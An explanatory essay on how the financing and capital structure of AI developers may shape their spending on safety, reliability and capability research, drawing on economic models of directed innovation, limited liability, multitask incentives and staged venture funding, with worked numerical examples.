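# How the financing of AI developers affects their safety and reliability work

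## Who pays for AI development, and what the question is

Training a large AI model costs a great deal of money before it earns any, mostly for computing power and for people who know how to use it. Venture investors, stock-market shareholders, parent companies, lenders, governments and donors provide some of that money. Most of them want it back with a profit, though donors do not and governments only sometimes do. People disagree about whether this difference affects the research. A developer that owes its investors a profit may put more effort into making AI systems powerful, and less into making them dependable and safe, than the same people would if a foundation or a ministry paid. Or the source of the money may matter little compared with what the founders believe and what their competitors are doing.

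### Who gets what

An organisation's capital structure is the mix of claims through which it raises money, and the rights attached to each. With debt, the organisation owes a fixed sum plus interest, and lenders collect before owners do. Equity means ownership shares. Shareholders get whatever remains after every other claim, and under limited liability they cannot lose more than they invested. Venture capital is equity that specialised funds buy in young private companies. A fund has to return money to its own investors within a set period, often about ten years, so it needs an exit, usually a sale of the company or a stock-market listing (an initial public offering, or IPO). A convertible note is a loan that its holder can later swap for shares. A grant gives the donor no claim on the organisation's money.

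Take an invented start-up. It borrows $30 million from a bank and owes $33 million with interest. It sells a $20 million convertible note, which ranks behind the bank and converts into a tenth of the shares. A venture fund pays $50 million for 40% of the shares, the founders keep 60%, and a foundation gives $5 million. Then a buyer takes over the company at one of three prices. (Real venture funds usually hold preferred shares, which put them ahead of the founders in a bad sale. The example ignores this, and interest on the note.)

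| Who ($ million) | Put in | Sale at 25 | Sale at 133 | Sale at 1,033 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank | 30 | 25 | 33 | 33 |
| Note holder | 20 | 0 | 20 | 100 |
| Venture fund | 50 | 0 | 32 | 360 |
| Founders | their work | 0 | 48 | 540 |
| Foundation | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

At the middle price, the note holder asks for the $20 million back, because a tenth of what remains after the bank is paid would be only $10 million. At the top price, the note holder converts, and the fund and the founders split the other $900 million. The bank receives the same amount at both prices, so it has no reason to want the company to gamble on the higher one. The fund gets eleven times as much at the top price as at the middle one. At the bottom price, it loses only its $50 million, even if the company failed because its product did $500 million of damage to strangers.

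Everything in the table is a cash-flow right, a right to a share of the money. Control rights, meaning the right to decide or to appoint those who decide, can go to other people. The Chinese developer DeepSeek largely separated the two when it took its first outside investment in June 2026. According to press reports summarised in *消息称DeepSeek已完成其首轮外部融资，筹集超500亿元* (杨, 2026), investors put in more than 50 billion yuan (about $7.4 billion) through a partnership managed by the chief executive, Liang Wenfeng. Ordinary investors got financial information and priority in later rounds but no votes, and they cannot sell for five years. The only investor to get votes was China's national AI fund, which invested 1 billion yuan directly, about 2% of the total.

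Legal form also affects control. A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose and the interests of the people the company affects. OpenAI and Anthropic are both public benefit corporations. The form binds a company only as long as the people with the votes want to keep it. Elon Musk's xAI, for example, had a version of this form but gave it up. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI developers on safety, found that xAI became a benefit corporation in April 2023 and ended that status in May 2024.

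### Who finances whom in December 2026

- OpenAI, a company under the control of a nonprofit foundation, had raised $181.9 billion of venture money by the end of June, on the count of PitchBook-NVCA's *Venture Monitor* (2026).
- Anthropic had raised $124.3 billion by the same count, and listed on Nasdaq on 19 November; Anthropic (2026) gives $93.5 billion for the public sale and $26.0 billion for a private sale alongside it.
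- Google DeepMind is part of Google and lives on its parent's revenue.
- Meta pays for AI out of its own revenue, mostly from advertising, and has public shareholders.
- xAI raised $20 billion in the first quarter, as GamesBeat's *AI fundings double VC deal value to $267.2B in Q1* reported, and merged into Musk's rocket company SpaceX, whose own listing in June brought in $85.7 billion according to Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, with valuation near $1.5 trillion* (2026).
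- DeepSeek ran without outside money until the June round, in which Liang personally supplied 20 billion of the 50 billion yuan.
- The Allen Institute for AI in Seattle, a nonprofit that the Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen set up in 2014, lives mainly on philanthropy and grants.

OpenAI is still seeking up to $20 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. In September it sought $30 billion at $1.4 trillion or more, and EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* attributes the reduction to weak investor interest. Anthropic's listing price implied a value of about $1.5 trillion, according to *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share* (Oreskovic, 2026). Investors don't pay such prices for present profits, so shareholders who bought at them need the companies to become much larger.

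Some of the shareholders are also suppliers. The seven buyers in Anthropic's private sale were AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and an arm of the chipmaker TSMC, all of which sell chips, computing services or the parts for them. OpenAI's $122 billion round in March included Nvidia, Amazon and Microsoft, according to Deutscher (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*. A chipmaker with shares in a developer can gain as both owner and seller when the developer trains a bigger model. Deutscher also cites a July report that OpenAI had more than $665 billion of chip and data-centre commitments. Like loans, these commitments require future payments, and so future revenue.

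Venture investment in AI firms worldwide reached $258.7 billion in 2025, according to the OECD's *Venture capital investments in artificial intelligence through 2025*. That was 61% of all venture capital, up from 30% in 2022. Investment has been faster in 2026. AI companies in the United States alone raised $355.9 billion in the first half of the year, 86% of all American venture investment, according to PitchBook-NVCA. The third quarter was slower. AI companies worldwide raised $102 billion of the $159 billion invested, or 64%, according to International Business Times' *AI is Taking Almost Two Thirds of All Venture Funding* (2026), which uses Crunchbase data.

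All of these totals are rough. Crunchbase's figure for AI in 2025 is $211 billion, nearly $50 billion below the OECD's, presumably because the two define "AI firm" and "venture deal" differently. Announced rounds can also include earlier commitments. Investors had already committed $15 billion of the $65 billion that Anthropic announced in May. The shares are also easy to mix up. Axios' *Open-source AI push could create troubles for venture capital* puts OpenAI and Anthropic together at over 60% of all American venture dollars in the first half of 2026. Their three big rounds in those months add up to $217 billion, which is 53% of the total and 61% of the AI portion, an extreme concentration by either measure.

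Venture totals also leave out what Google and Meta spend on their own AI. AIAIAI.FYI's *AI investment ticker*, a running tally, counts $496.7 billion of capital spending by Amazon, Alphabet (Google's parent), Microsoft and Meta in the first nine months of 2026. The companies' filings do not separate spending on AI from spending on other data centres, so the AI share is unknown, but it could easily be as large as the venture total.

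### Capability, reliability and safety work

Capability work is research and engineering meant to make AI systems able to do more, such as a larger training run or a better way to teach a model to write software. Reliability work makes a deployed system do its intended task correctly and consistently. For example, law firms will pay for an AI legal assistant that invents fewer court cases. Safety work lowers the chance of serious harm from AI, including harm to people who are not customers. It includes testing whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon and whether it behaves differently when nobody appears to be monitoring it. A customer who wants help with a spreadsheet gets almost nothing from either test. Most of the benefit is an externality, meaning that it goes to people outside the transaction.

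If financing affects research at all, there is reason to expect it to affect reliability and safety differently, since investors can earn money on reliability but mostly not on safety. But a single project can belong under all three headings. The standard example is reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of a model's answers, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and the first model is then trained to give answers that the second rates highly. Researchers concerned with safety did much of the early work because they wanted to give machines goals that nobody could write down as a formula.

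Training language models with human feedback turned out to be very good for business. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues at OpenAI, 2022) found that people preferred answers from a model trained this way with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to answers from the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. The trained models also made things up less often, and produced about 25% less toxic text when the prompt asked for respectful answers. OpenAI built ChatGPT with the same method later that year. The work was plainly capability, reliability and safety work at once. It also has a safety drawback, because people tend to reward answers that agree with them and models learn to flatter.

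The "safety share" of a developer's effort is hard to measure because it depends on what counts as safety work. Imagine a laboratory with 100 researchers. Ten test for dangerous abilities or study how models work inside, twenty do human-feedback training, and seventy do everything else. The safety share is 30% if human-feedback training counts as safety work and 10% if it doesn't, and a developer that wants to look responsible will report 30%. Now suppose investors press for revenue and management moves five of the ten into human-feedback training. The narrow share falls from 10% to 5%, but the broad share stays at 30%. A broad definition can therefore hide the shift that critics of investor financing worry about, while a narrow one leaves out useful safety work that is also commercially valuable.

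### The causal question and two obstacles

The question is how the source of a developer's money changes what it works on and how carefully it tests and releases what it builds. An ideal study would compare the same research group, with the same people and ideas in the same year, under funding from investors, a government and a donor. Researchers can observe only one of these cases, so they have to compare different developers, or one developer before and after its financing changes, and hope that nothing else important differs.

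Usually something does, because founders choose their financiers. This is the selection problem. Suppose five founders would give 30% of their effort to safety no matter who paid, and five others would give 10%. If the first five take donations and the other five take venture capital, a survey will find a gap of 20 percentage points between donor-funded and investor-funded laboratories. The money caused none of it. In general:

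observed gap = effect of the money + gap that would have existed anyway

It is also unclear which way the second term leans in AI, because concern about safety may lead founders either to avoid investors or to seek them out. OpenAI began as a nonprofit that its founders wanted to keep "unencumbered by profit incentives", a phrase quoted by the Future of Life Institute. But some of the founders who talk most about danger have concluded that they need to be at the frontier to do any good, and have raised money from investors to get there. Safe Superintelligence, named for its aim and co-founded by OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, tied for the largest venture round in the world in the third quarter of 2026, at $5 billion. If such founders are more careful than average, a plain comparison will make investors' money look better for safety than it is.

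Founders choose their investors as well as the terms of investment. DeepSeek's managers reportedly vetted the people behind the funds that wanted to invest, to keep out unwelcome investors. A founder with that much bargaining power can pick investors who already agree with the plan. If the company later does what its investors like, it is hard to say who influenced whom.

Investors' money also determines how large a developer can become. OpenAI added a for-profit arm to raise funds, and 杨 attributes DeepSeek's first outside round to the rising cost of computing and the competition for talent. No foundation has offered anyone $100 billion to train AI models. It may therefore not be possible to do the same frontier research with donors' money, and the realistic alternative to a very large investor-funded developer is a much smaller laboratory that does different work.

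It is therefore unclear whether to count the amount a developer spends on safety or the share of its budget. A nonprofit that spends $100 million a year and gives 30% to safety spends $30 million on it. A company that spends $20 billion and gives 3% spends $600 million on safety and $19.4 billion on everything else. If anyone can use safety research once it is published, the company contributes twenty times as much. If the danger grows with the capability work, the ratio of safety to other spending matters more, and the nonprofit looks far better. People who agree on these figures can still disagree about whether investors' money made AI development safer.

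Comparing only developers of equal size removes one distortion, since large laboratories differ from small ones in many ways unrelated to shareholders. But it also excludes what may be the main way investors matter, which is by making the developer larger. Investors' effect on a developer of a given size is separate from their effect through size, and the two could have opposite signs.

A similar problem arises with government funding. According to the OECD, decades of government-funded research laid the scientific foundations of AI, and venture capital then paid for scaling it up and selling it. Public money mostly came early, when the systems were too weak to do much harm and nobody had a product to rush out. A researcher who compares publicly funded AI work with investor-funded work is therefore largely comparing the 1990s with the 2020s.

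## What economic theory says about the direction of research

Since nobody can run the ideal study, it helps to work out what any profit-seeking owner would want researchers to do. In the economic theory of directed technical change, researchers work on whatever they expect to be most profitable. Acemoglu (2002), in *Directed Technical Change*, describes two forces. The price effect draws inventors towards scarce inputs, because goods that need them sell for more, while the market-size effect draws them towards abundant inputs, because more people can use the invention. Which effect is stronger depends on the elasticity of substitution, a measure of how easily one input can replace the other. Acemoglu (2023), in *Distorted Innovation*, suggests that the theory may explain why technology has come to favour educated workers over the last eighty years, while their numbers were growing fast.

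### Clean and dirty technology

The version closest to AI safety is about pollution. Acemoglu, Aghion and colleagues (2012), in *The Environment and Directed Technical Change*, imagine an economy that makes its goods from a clean input and a dirty one, such as electricity from wind and from coal. At the start of each period, a fixed number of scientists choose which of the two to work on. A scientist who succeeds makes one machine better by a fixed percentage and has a monopoly on it for one period. So each scientist compares the expected profit from clean research, Πc, with the expected profit from dirty research, Πd:

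Πc/Πd = (ηc/ηd) × (pc/pd)^(1/(1−α)) × (Lc/Ld) × (Ac/Ad)

If the ratio is above 1, clean research pays better. Each term on the right compares the two sectors in one respect:

- η is research productivity, the chance that a scientist's project succeeds.
- p is the price of the input. Better machines are worth more to a sector whose product sells for more, and this usually favours the backward sector, whose product is scarcer. (α, between 0 and 1, measures how much production relies on machines as opposed to labour.)
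- L is the number of workers in the sector, which stands for market size. More workers need more machines.
- A is existing knowledge, the average quality of the machines so far. Ten per cent on top of a good machine is worth more than ten per cent on top of a poor one.

Pollution appears nowhere in the equation, because nobody pays for it.

The terms depend on each other. Better dirty machines make the dirty input cheaper, which discourages further dirty research, but they also draw workers and buyers into the dirty sector. When the inputs are easy to substitute, the larger market outweighs the lower price. Leaving aside research productivity and a small correction for progress within the period, the ratio of clean to dirty research profits is then (Ac/Ad)^((1−α)(ε−1)), where ε is the elasticity of substitution. With α = 1/3 and ε = 4, the exponent is 2. Clean research then earns about a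 quarter as much as dirty research if clean machines are half as good as dirty ones, so every scientist chooses dirty research. If that improves dirty machines by 10%, clean research earns only about a fifth as much in the next period. An early lead is enough to make the gap keep growing, even if nobody prefers pollution.

A subsidy can redirect research to the clean technology. With the same numbers, a government would have to multiply the profits of clean research by a little over four. All scientists would then switch to clean research, clean machines would improve by 10% a period, and after eight periods they would be far enough ahead for the government to stop paying. If the government waits five periods before it starts, it has to multiply clean profits by more than eleven and keep paying for thirteen periods. Waiting makes the switch harder because the dirty technology keeps improving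 in the meantime, a conclusion Acemoglu and colleagues also reach.

The temporary subsidy works only if the inputs are close substitutes (ε of at least 1/(1−α), or 1.5 here). If they are weaker substitutes, growth in the clean sector also raises demand for the dirty input, and the government has to intervene permanently. If they are complements, so that more of one makes the other more useful (ε below 1), research goes to the less advanced sector without any subsidy. But growth then requires ever more of both inputs, so only ending growth prevents the environmental disaster. Even when the inputs are close substitutes, Acemoglu and colleagues would combine a research subsidy with a carbon tax, because a tax high enough to redirect research by itself would do needless economic damage.

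Gans (2024), in *Regulating the Direction of Innovation*, describes how light-water nuclear reactors gained an early lead that lasted. Heavy-water reactors at first cost less to run and were probably safer. But light-water reactors took the lead when the military used them in nuclear submarines. Private investment followed as companies built on that work for civilian power, and the alternatives fell behind.

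Research seems to respond to profit roughly as the theory predicts. Acemoglu reviews the evidence, much of it from medicine and energy. When American policy changes enlarged the market for certain vaccines, or protected their makers from lawsuits, clinical trials of those vaccines became 2.5 times as likely. Another study found that a 1% larger market for a type of drug led to about 4% more new non-generic drugs. When fuel taxes rose, carmakers filed more patents on clean technology and fewer on dirty technology, though firms tended to keep patenting in the field they already knew. This evidence concerns what customers and governments will pay for, and doesn't show that one kind of investor directs research differently from another.

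### What the theory implies for AI safety

It isn't obvious what counts as clean and dirty in AI. One possibility is two rival ways of building the same product, such as AI systems whose reasoning people can inspect and systems whose reasoning they can't. Customers could use either, so the two are close substitutes, and the argument about early leads applies in full. If the opaque kind is ahead, researchers will keep working on it because it is more profitable, and funding the inspectable kind does more good early than late.

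Most safety work changes or tests the capable model rather than producing a rival to it. Safety and capability then look more like complements than substitutes, and research should shift towards whichever lags. That seems plausible for reliability, since a law firm whose assistant is already very capable will pay more for accuracy than for further capability. But the shift depends on buyers paying more for the lagging quality. The people who would benefit from a model's resistance to misuse by terrorists are not negotiating with the developer, so the price of that resistance doesn't rise as models become more dangerous. The market should therefore correct a lag in reliability but mostly fail to correct one in safety.

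How large is the resulting error? Acemoglu compares the mix of technologies that a market produces with the mix that would be best for society, in a model with two technologies. If both earn the same markup over cost, and only technology 2 harms outsiders, then

best ratio of technology 2 to technology 1 = market ratio × (1−τ)^(σ/(1−δσ))

Here τ is the harm from technology 2 as a share of its value, σ measures how easily one technology can replace the other, and δ measures how much past work in a field helps future work in it. In estimates from car patents over five-year periods, τ is 0.13 and the exponent is between 5 and 6. A harm of 13% therefore means that the best ratio of dirty to clean technology is 44% of the market's ratio, or 57% over ten-year periods. This τ includes only damage to the United States; if damage to the whole world is included, τ rises to 0.94 and the best policy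 is close to shutting fossil-fuel technology down. Harm to outsiders can thus distort research far more than its size would suggest, because researchers build on each other's work.

Markups distort research too. Acemoglu estimates that companies charge 170% above cost for cures and 46% above cost for prevention. On those figures, the best ratio of cures to prevention is less than half the ratio the market produces. A developer whose model is more capable than any other can likewise charge well above cost, but may get no such premium for having the safest model.

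Acemoglu calls all these estimates suggestive, and nobody has comparable ones for AI safety. For AI, the theory predicts the direction of the error but not its size.

### A developer with 100 researchers

An innovation's appropriability is the share of its value that the innovator captures. There are two reasons to expect it to be low for safety. First, the beneficiaries are often not customers, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) argues that companies have less reason to prevent harms that are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace. Second, rivals can use the results of a company's safety research. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) concludes that this, combined with large upfront costs, probably leads companies to supply too little exploratory safety research. Rivals can use the results of capability research as well, so the effect on the direction of research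 depends on whether they benefit more from safety research. A developer that captured a tenth of the value of each would do too little research but divide it correctly between the two.

Take a developer with 100 researchers. It puts s of them on safety and c on capability, and tries to make a√s + b√c as large as possible, where a and b are the values it places on each kind of work. The square roots stand for diminishing returns. The first 25 people on a problem produce 5 units of progress, and the next 75 add only 5 more. The best division is the one at which moving one more person either way gains nothing, so that

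a/(2√s) = b/(2√c), and therefore s/c = (a/b)²

If society values both kinds of work equally, then a = b, and society would want 50 of the developer's 100 people on safety. But the developer captures 30% of the value of safety work and 60% of the value of capability work, so for the developer a/b is one half. Because s/c is the square of a/b, s/c is one quarter, and the developer puts 20 people on safety and 80 on capability work.

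So far it makes no difference who owns the developer. A family, a pension fund and a venture fund would all choose 20 if they cared only about profit. Ownership starts to matter when safety work takes longer to pay off than capability work, because owners discount later income at different rates. Suppose that capability work pays off now and safety work pays off in eight years, perhaps because regulators and customers take that long to start demanding it. An owner who requires a 5% annual return values a dollar due in eight years at 68 cents today, while one who requires 25% values it at 17 cents. The table gives the number of researchers, out of 100, that each kind of owner would put on safety.

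| What the owner counts | Both pay off now | Safety in 8 years, 5% return | Safety in 8 years, 25% return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the value it captures | 20 | 10 | 1 |
| The full value to society | 50 | 31 | 3 |

Moving from a patient investor to an impatient one is a modest change, but it cuts safety research by nine tenths. The size of the cut depends heavily on how long safety research takes to pay off. If it takes two years, the patient investor chooses 17 safety researchers and the impatient one 9. If safety and capability take equally long, both choose 20. The results also depend on the use of square roots. With fourth roots, which make extra researchers less useful, the three figures in the top row become 28, 19 and 4.

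Suppose the developer can also do reliability work, which society values as much as capability or safety work, and customers pay for it promptly enough for the developer to capture 60% of its value. Society would assign 33 researchers to each, but the developer assigns about 44 to reliability, 44 to capability and 11 to safety. With an impatient investor and an eight-year delay in the returns from safety work, the developer assigns almost no one to safety and equal numbers to reliability and capability. An investor-funded developer might therefore make very dependable products and still neglect safety.

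In these examples safety competes only with other research, but real developers also need computing power to serve customers. Li Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, studies a laboratory that starts with 50% of its computing power on capability research, 5% on safety and 45% on customers, and asks where a regulator should find more for safety. Taking it from capability research gives safety knowledge more time to accumulate but delays better models, while taking it from customers keeps progress on schedule. Which option harms customers less depends on how much of capability research's computing power could serve them once the research is finished. If customers would then have more than about 63.5% of the total, taking the extra computing power from them harms them less. Below that share, some of it should come from capability research too.

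Gan also finds that safety work paid for by customers should come early, because knowledge gained early lowers the danger at every later stage. An investor who discounts distant payoffs wants to put safety work off. In Gan's scenario, early safety work cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51%. The 75% figure is a judgement from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, so the size of the fall is illustrative. Gan's regulator has no shareholders and cares only about danger, delay and lost services.

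### Who pays for safety in a market for AI models

In the example the developer captures 30% of the value of safety simply by assumption. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, works out what a developer would earn from safety when it sells its model to other businesses. One provider owns the model and several client firms compete with each other while using it. Tsoy's illustration is a group of travel agencies with AI chatbots. If a chatbot gives a customer bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, the agency's reputation suffers and the provider's doesn't. Events run in this order:

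1. The provider decides how much to spend on making the model safer, for example by collecting more training data.
2. Each client bargains separately with the provider over the fee for using the model.
3. Each client decides how much to spend on making its own version safer still.
4. The clients compete for customers.

Accidents become rarer as safety data grows, but each extra batch helps less. The provider's data helps every client, though it fits each client's business less well than the client's own data does. The provider bears none of the cost of accidents, so its only reason to spend on safety is that clients will pay a higher fee for a safer model. (An extension that makes the provider liable gives similar results.)

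The clients generally spend more on safety than would maximise the profits of the whole industry, including the provider's. A client with fewer accidents has lower costs and takes business from its rivals. That business is a gain for the client but only a transfer within the industry. If there are five clients, their products are moderately close substitutes, and doubling the safety data halves the accidents, Tsoy's formulas imply that each client aims for about 50% more safety data than would be best for the industry. If the provider does more safety work, the clients do less, but the total never falls.

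The provider may spend too little on safety because it pays for the work before bargaining with clients, and each client then keeps part of the gain. Suppose clients pay by subscription, the provider gets half of the gain in each negotiation, and quadrupling the provider's data only doubles its usefulness to a client. As long as the clients do some safety work of their own, the provider then collects roughly a quarter of the data that would be best for the industry. The clients would together be willing to pay for more, but they don't because each bargains alone. If the provider does so much that clients stop their own safety work, its spending can be either too high or too low.

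Tsoy finds that minimum safety standards, for the provider or the clients, never reduce total safety investment, though strict ones can reduce profits enough to drive the provider out of the market. In an earlier model, from *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025), one general-purpose provider and one specialist share revenue, and a weak standard can lower safety. Tsoy attributes the difference to that model's simpler treatment of costs and its lack of competition and explicit bargaining. Predictions about regulation evidently depend a good deal on how the theorist models the market.

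Tsoy's model leaves out catastrophic risk. It covers accidents such as toxic answers and unqualified advice, which happen in proportion to use and embarrass the client. Preventing them is mostly reliability work, and the company that trains the model may do too little of it even though a market for it exists. A pandemic started with a model's help would mainly harm people who are neither provider nor client, so bargaining over fees gives the provider no reason to prevent it.

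### How much of this depends on the investor

The problem of uncaptured value arises with any owner who wants a profit, not only with venture capital investors. Google, for example, needs no venture money and still has no customer for most safety work. Competition can make the problem worse for any owner, because each laboratory in a race bears only part of the danger that its own speed adds (Gan 2026, *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*).

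Diversified investors have a reason to want safety but may not pay for it. Someone who owns shares in the whole economy would lose from an AI disaster even if one developer profited. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (2026) models investors in AI capacity who allow for their exposure to such a shared loss but take its probability as given. Each would accept a lower price for the shares, and none would pay to make the disaster less likely. An investor large enough to change the developer's behaviour might act differently.

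Donors and governments will not necessarily choose the bottom row of the table either. A donor would have to care about outsiders and be willing to wait. If a foundation counts the full value of safety but wants results as urgently as the 25% investor, it puts 3 researchers on safety, while a patient investor who cares only about profit puts 10. A government may want capability for its own reasons, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that governments increasingly treat AI as economically and strategically important. Acemoglu suggests that many AI researchers value matching human performance more than building tools that help people, which would pull research toward the first goal even if nobody expected a profit.

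A developer's incentives can also change without a change of owner. If the law made the developer with 100 researchers pay for enough of the harm it causes that preventing harm was worth as much to it as capability, it would put 50 of them on safety, assuming that both kinds of work bring benefits immediately. Gans finds that liability often works better than banning a technology or a line of research in advance, because liability leads researchers to consider possible harm while it is still uncertain. Limited liability restricts this effect, since a company can't pay for a catastrophe that costs more than it owns. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* treats public grants as essential for exploratory safety research, and suggests compulsory insurance as a further way to make the industry fund it jointly.

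Gans also argues against spreading research money across rival technologies. If the leading technology is worth 1 but turns out to do 1.5 of harm, society should abandon it. But if more research raises its value to 2, it is worth keeping despite the harm. So it can make sense to put even more money into a technology that might prove harmful. On this view, investors who fund capability could be doing the right thing without intending to. The argument depends on the harm staying at 1.5 while the technology improves. For AI, many of the harms people worry about most, such as help with weapons or a loss of human control, would grow with capability. If the harm doubles along with the value, the extra research turns a loss of 0.5 into a loss of 1.

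Venture capital could differ from other financing in the return it requires. Venture funds look for high returns partly because many of their companies fail, and a payoff that arrives after a company has failed is worth nothing to them. In the example, the required return matters only if safety pays off later than capability, which isn't always the case. A developer can lose customers in the same month as a safety failure. And investors who buy in at a trillion-dollar valuation are already counting on distant profits. Whether investors' impatience affects the research also depends on who controls the company. DeepSeek's investors have almost no votes, so Liang Wenfeng need not use their required return when he decides what its researchers do.

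## How investors' claims and deadlines could change a developer's choices

Investors' impatience could lead a developer to give safety less priority, and so could limited liability, funding in instalments, fund deadlines, pressure from the stock market and paying staff in shares. Economists worked out most of the theory long before anyone applied it to AI, and much of it implies that the same features could also lead a developer to give safety more priority.

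### Losses that stop at zero

Jensen and Meckling (1976), in *Agency costs and the theory of the firm*, imagine an entrepreneur who puts $10,000 into a firm and wants to borrow $100 million. With so little to lose, the entrepreneur would favour risky projects with large potential returns, keeping most of the gain if one succeeded and leaving the lenders with most of the loss if it failed. Suppose a firm owes its lenders 100 and has two possible projects. The safe project returns 110 for certain, while the gamble returns 200 or nothing with equal probability, so 100 on average. After repaying the lenders, the owners would keep 10 from the safe project but an average of 50 from the gamble, so they choose the gamble even though its average total return is lower. The lenders then collect an average of 50 instead of the 100 they are owed.

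Lenders can anticipate this temptation, as Jensen and Meckling point out. They will lend less for the same promised repayment, or write limits on the firm's conduct into the loan. The owners bear the cost either way, so they have a reason to accept limits. But the people an AI system might harm have no contract with the firm, so they can't set terms.

Courts can make a firm compensate the people it harms, but only up to what the firm has. Shavell (1986) explains in *The Judgment Proof Problem* that someone with $30,000 treats a possible liability of $100,000 like one of $30,000. Suppose a precaution costs 1 and cuts the chance of a harm of 100 from 5% to 1%. The expected harm falls from 5 to 1, so society gains 4 at a cost of 1. Under strict liability, where a firm pays for any harm it causes, a firm worth 10 saves only 4% of 10, or 0.4, so it declines the precaution. Only a firm worth more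 than 25 would gain by taking it. Under a negligence rule, where a firm pays only if it failed to take proper care, the precaution removes the whole 5% risk of paying, so any firm worth more than 20 would gain by taking it.

| Firm's worth | Saved under strict liability | Saved under negligence | Takes the precaution (cost 1)? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.4 | 0.5 | No |
| 22 | 0.88 | 1.1 | Only under negligence |
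| 40 | 1.6 | 2 | Yes |
| 100 | 4 | 5 | Yes |

Firms that can't pay for all the harm they cause also take on too many dangerous activities. Without the precaution, the firm worth 10 expects to pay 0.5 for accidents, so it would run a project that earns 1 and does 5 of harm on average.

By this reasoning, equity can make a developer more careful because its owners have more to lose. The owners of a firm with assets of 40 and debts of 30 have only 10 at stake and skip the precaution, but they would take it if they had raised all 40 by selling shares. A rising valuation has the same effect, as does a rich parent company if courts let victims collect from it.

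Having more assets doesn't always lead to more care. Friehe (2007), in *A note on judgment proofness and risk aversion*, shows that risk-averse people with few assets may spend more on care than people who could pay damages in full. A founder whose entire fortune is in one company might behave this way, but a venture fund with dozens of companies probably won't. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a 2025 chapter in the Harvard Law Review, notes that funds hoping for one or two huge successes have an incentive to encourage high-risk strategies.

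The benefit of equity is also limited when the possible harm exceeds anything a firm could be worth, because shareholders can't lose more than the firm's value. For example, a developer worth $1.5 trillion, about Anthropic's value at its listing, might risk a catastrophe that would cost $15 trillion. Lowering the chance of that catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points would be worth $15 billion to society but at most $1.5 billion to the shareholders. The same developer would have a full financial incentive to prevent an accident costing $1 billion if courts held it liable.

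Compulsory insurance closes the gap only if insurers can check how careful the firm is. In the example, an insurer that can check charges 5 without the precaution and 1 with it, so even the firm worth 10 takes the precaution. An insurer that can't check has to charge the same either way. Shavell finds that a fully insured firm then takes no care, which is usually worse than having no insurance. An insurer of AI developers would need to tell good safety work from bad.

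### Work that nobody can measure

Some American school systems have considered paying teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Critics replied that teachers would drill pupils for the tests and neglect curiosity and writing. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) turned this objection into a general theory. In the model, a worker divides attention between tasks that are equally tiring per hour, and earns a fixed sum plus a rate for each result the employer can measure. If the employer can measure only one task, even a small bonus for it draws attention away from the other, because an extra hour on the other earns nothing. The best contract can therefore be a flat wage, even when the employer has a good measure of one task. Alternatively, the employer can split the job, giving one person the measurable tasks and a strong bonus, and another person the remaining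 tasks and a salary.

Investors can measure a developer's revenue and user numbers and compare its models' test scores, but they can't easily tell whether a team searched hard enough for dangerous abilities, especially when it found none. A bonus for revenue or an early release is therefore likely to damage safety more than reliability, since customers notice mistakes and complain. To avoid this, a developer could put its safety testers in a separate team on fixed pay.

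This theory concerns owners who want both tasks done but can observe only one. If shareholders don't care about harm to outsiders, a developer that neglects safety is doing what they want, and better measurement won't help. A government agency that pays by milestone or a foundation that counts publications creates the same distortion as investors do. The distortion depends on how closely rewards follow measured results, and that link is usually tighter for a founder with shares than for a scientist on a grant.

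Shares have one advantage over revenue bonuses. Holmstrom and Milgrom find that people who own the long-run value of an asset can safely be given stronger incentives to produce, because they lose money if they wear the asset out. For example, franchise owners have strong incentives, while the managers of identical company-owned shops may have none. A founder with shares loses money if the developer's reputation suffers, so the founder has a reason to maintain reliability even where nobody measures it.

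### Instalments and deadlines

Venture funds rarely provide all the money at once, and some research gets funded only because investors can stop paying. Suppose a project needs 10 now and 40 in two years, and has a one in five chance of being worth 200. An investor who had to pay all 50 at the start would refuse, because the expected return is only 40. An investor who can pay 10 now, and the other 40 only if the project works, will spend 18 on average for the same expected return.

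Gompers (1995), in *Optimal Investment, Monitoring, and the Staging of Venture Capital*, studied 794 venture-backed firms and found that investors checked on them more often in industries with few tangible assets and heavy research spending. AI start-ups fit that description well, and needing something to show at each check can leave them less time for slower work. For example, if safety work would raise a project's final value from 200 to 210 but delay a demonstration, it might cut the chance of getting the second payment from 20% to 18%. The expected value would then fall from 40 to 37.8, giving the firm a financial reason to postpone the safety work.

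A fund's own deadline matters too. *Investor Horizon and the Life Cycle of Innovative Firms* (2016) finds that funds with more time left choose younger companies, whose stock of patents then grows significantly more. Because funds choose their companies, this doesn't show that time pressure changed anyone's research, and patents measure invention rather than safety. *The Lifecycle of Venture Capital Funds*, by Montag, Haran Rosen and colleagues, finds that companies backed early in a fund's life get closer monitoring and better access to further money, so a long horizon doesn't mean that investors leave founders alone.

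If investors paid everything upfront, researchers would not have to work toward the next demonstration, but investors would give up the option to stop funding the project. In Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf's model (*Financing Risk and Innovation*, 2014), investors who fear that later funding will dry up can protect a company by paying more at the start. Doing so loses them some of the value of being able to stop, so they tend to back less innovative companies. Roth, of Stanford's business school, concludes that the best schedule depends on how much efficiency a company gains from early money compared with what investors gain from waiting. The option to stop could even help safety if investors abandoned a project after an alarming test, but they would do so only if the result threatened their returns.

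Some of the largest developers no longer fit this picture, since Anthropic is now publicly listed and DeepSeek's investors are locked in for five years. If instalments and deadlines matter, they should matter most for smaller companies that will run out of money within a year or two.

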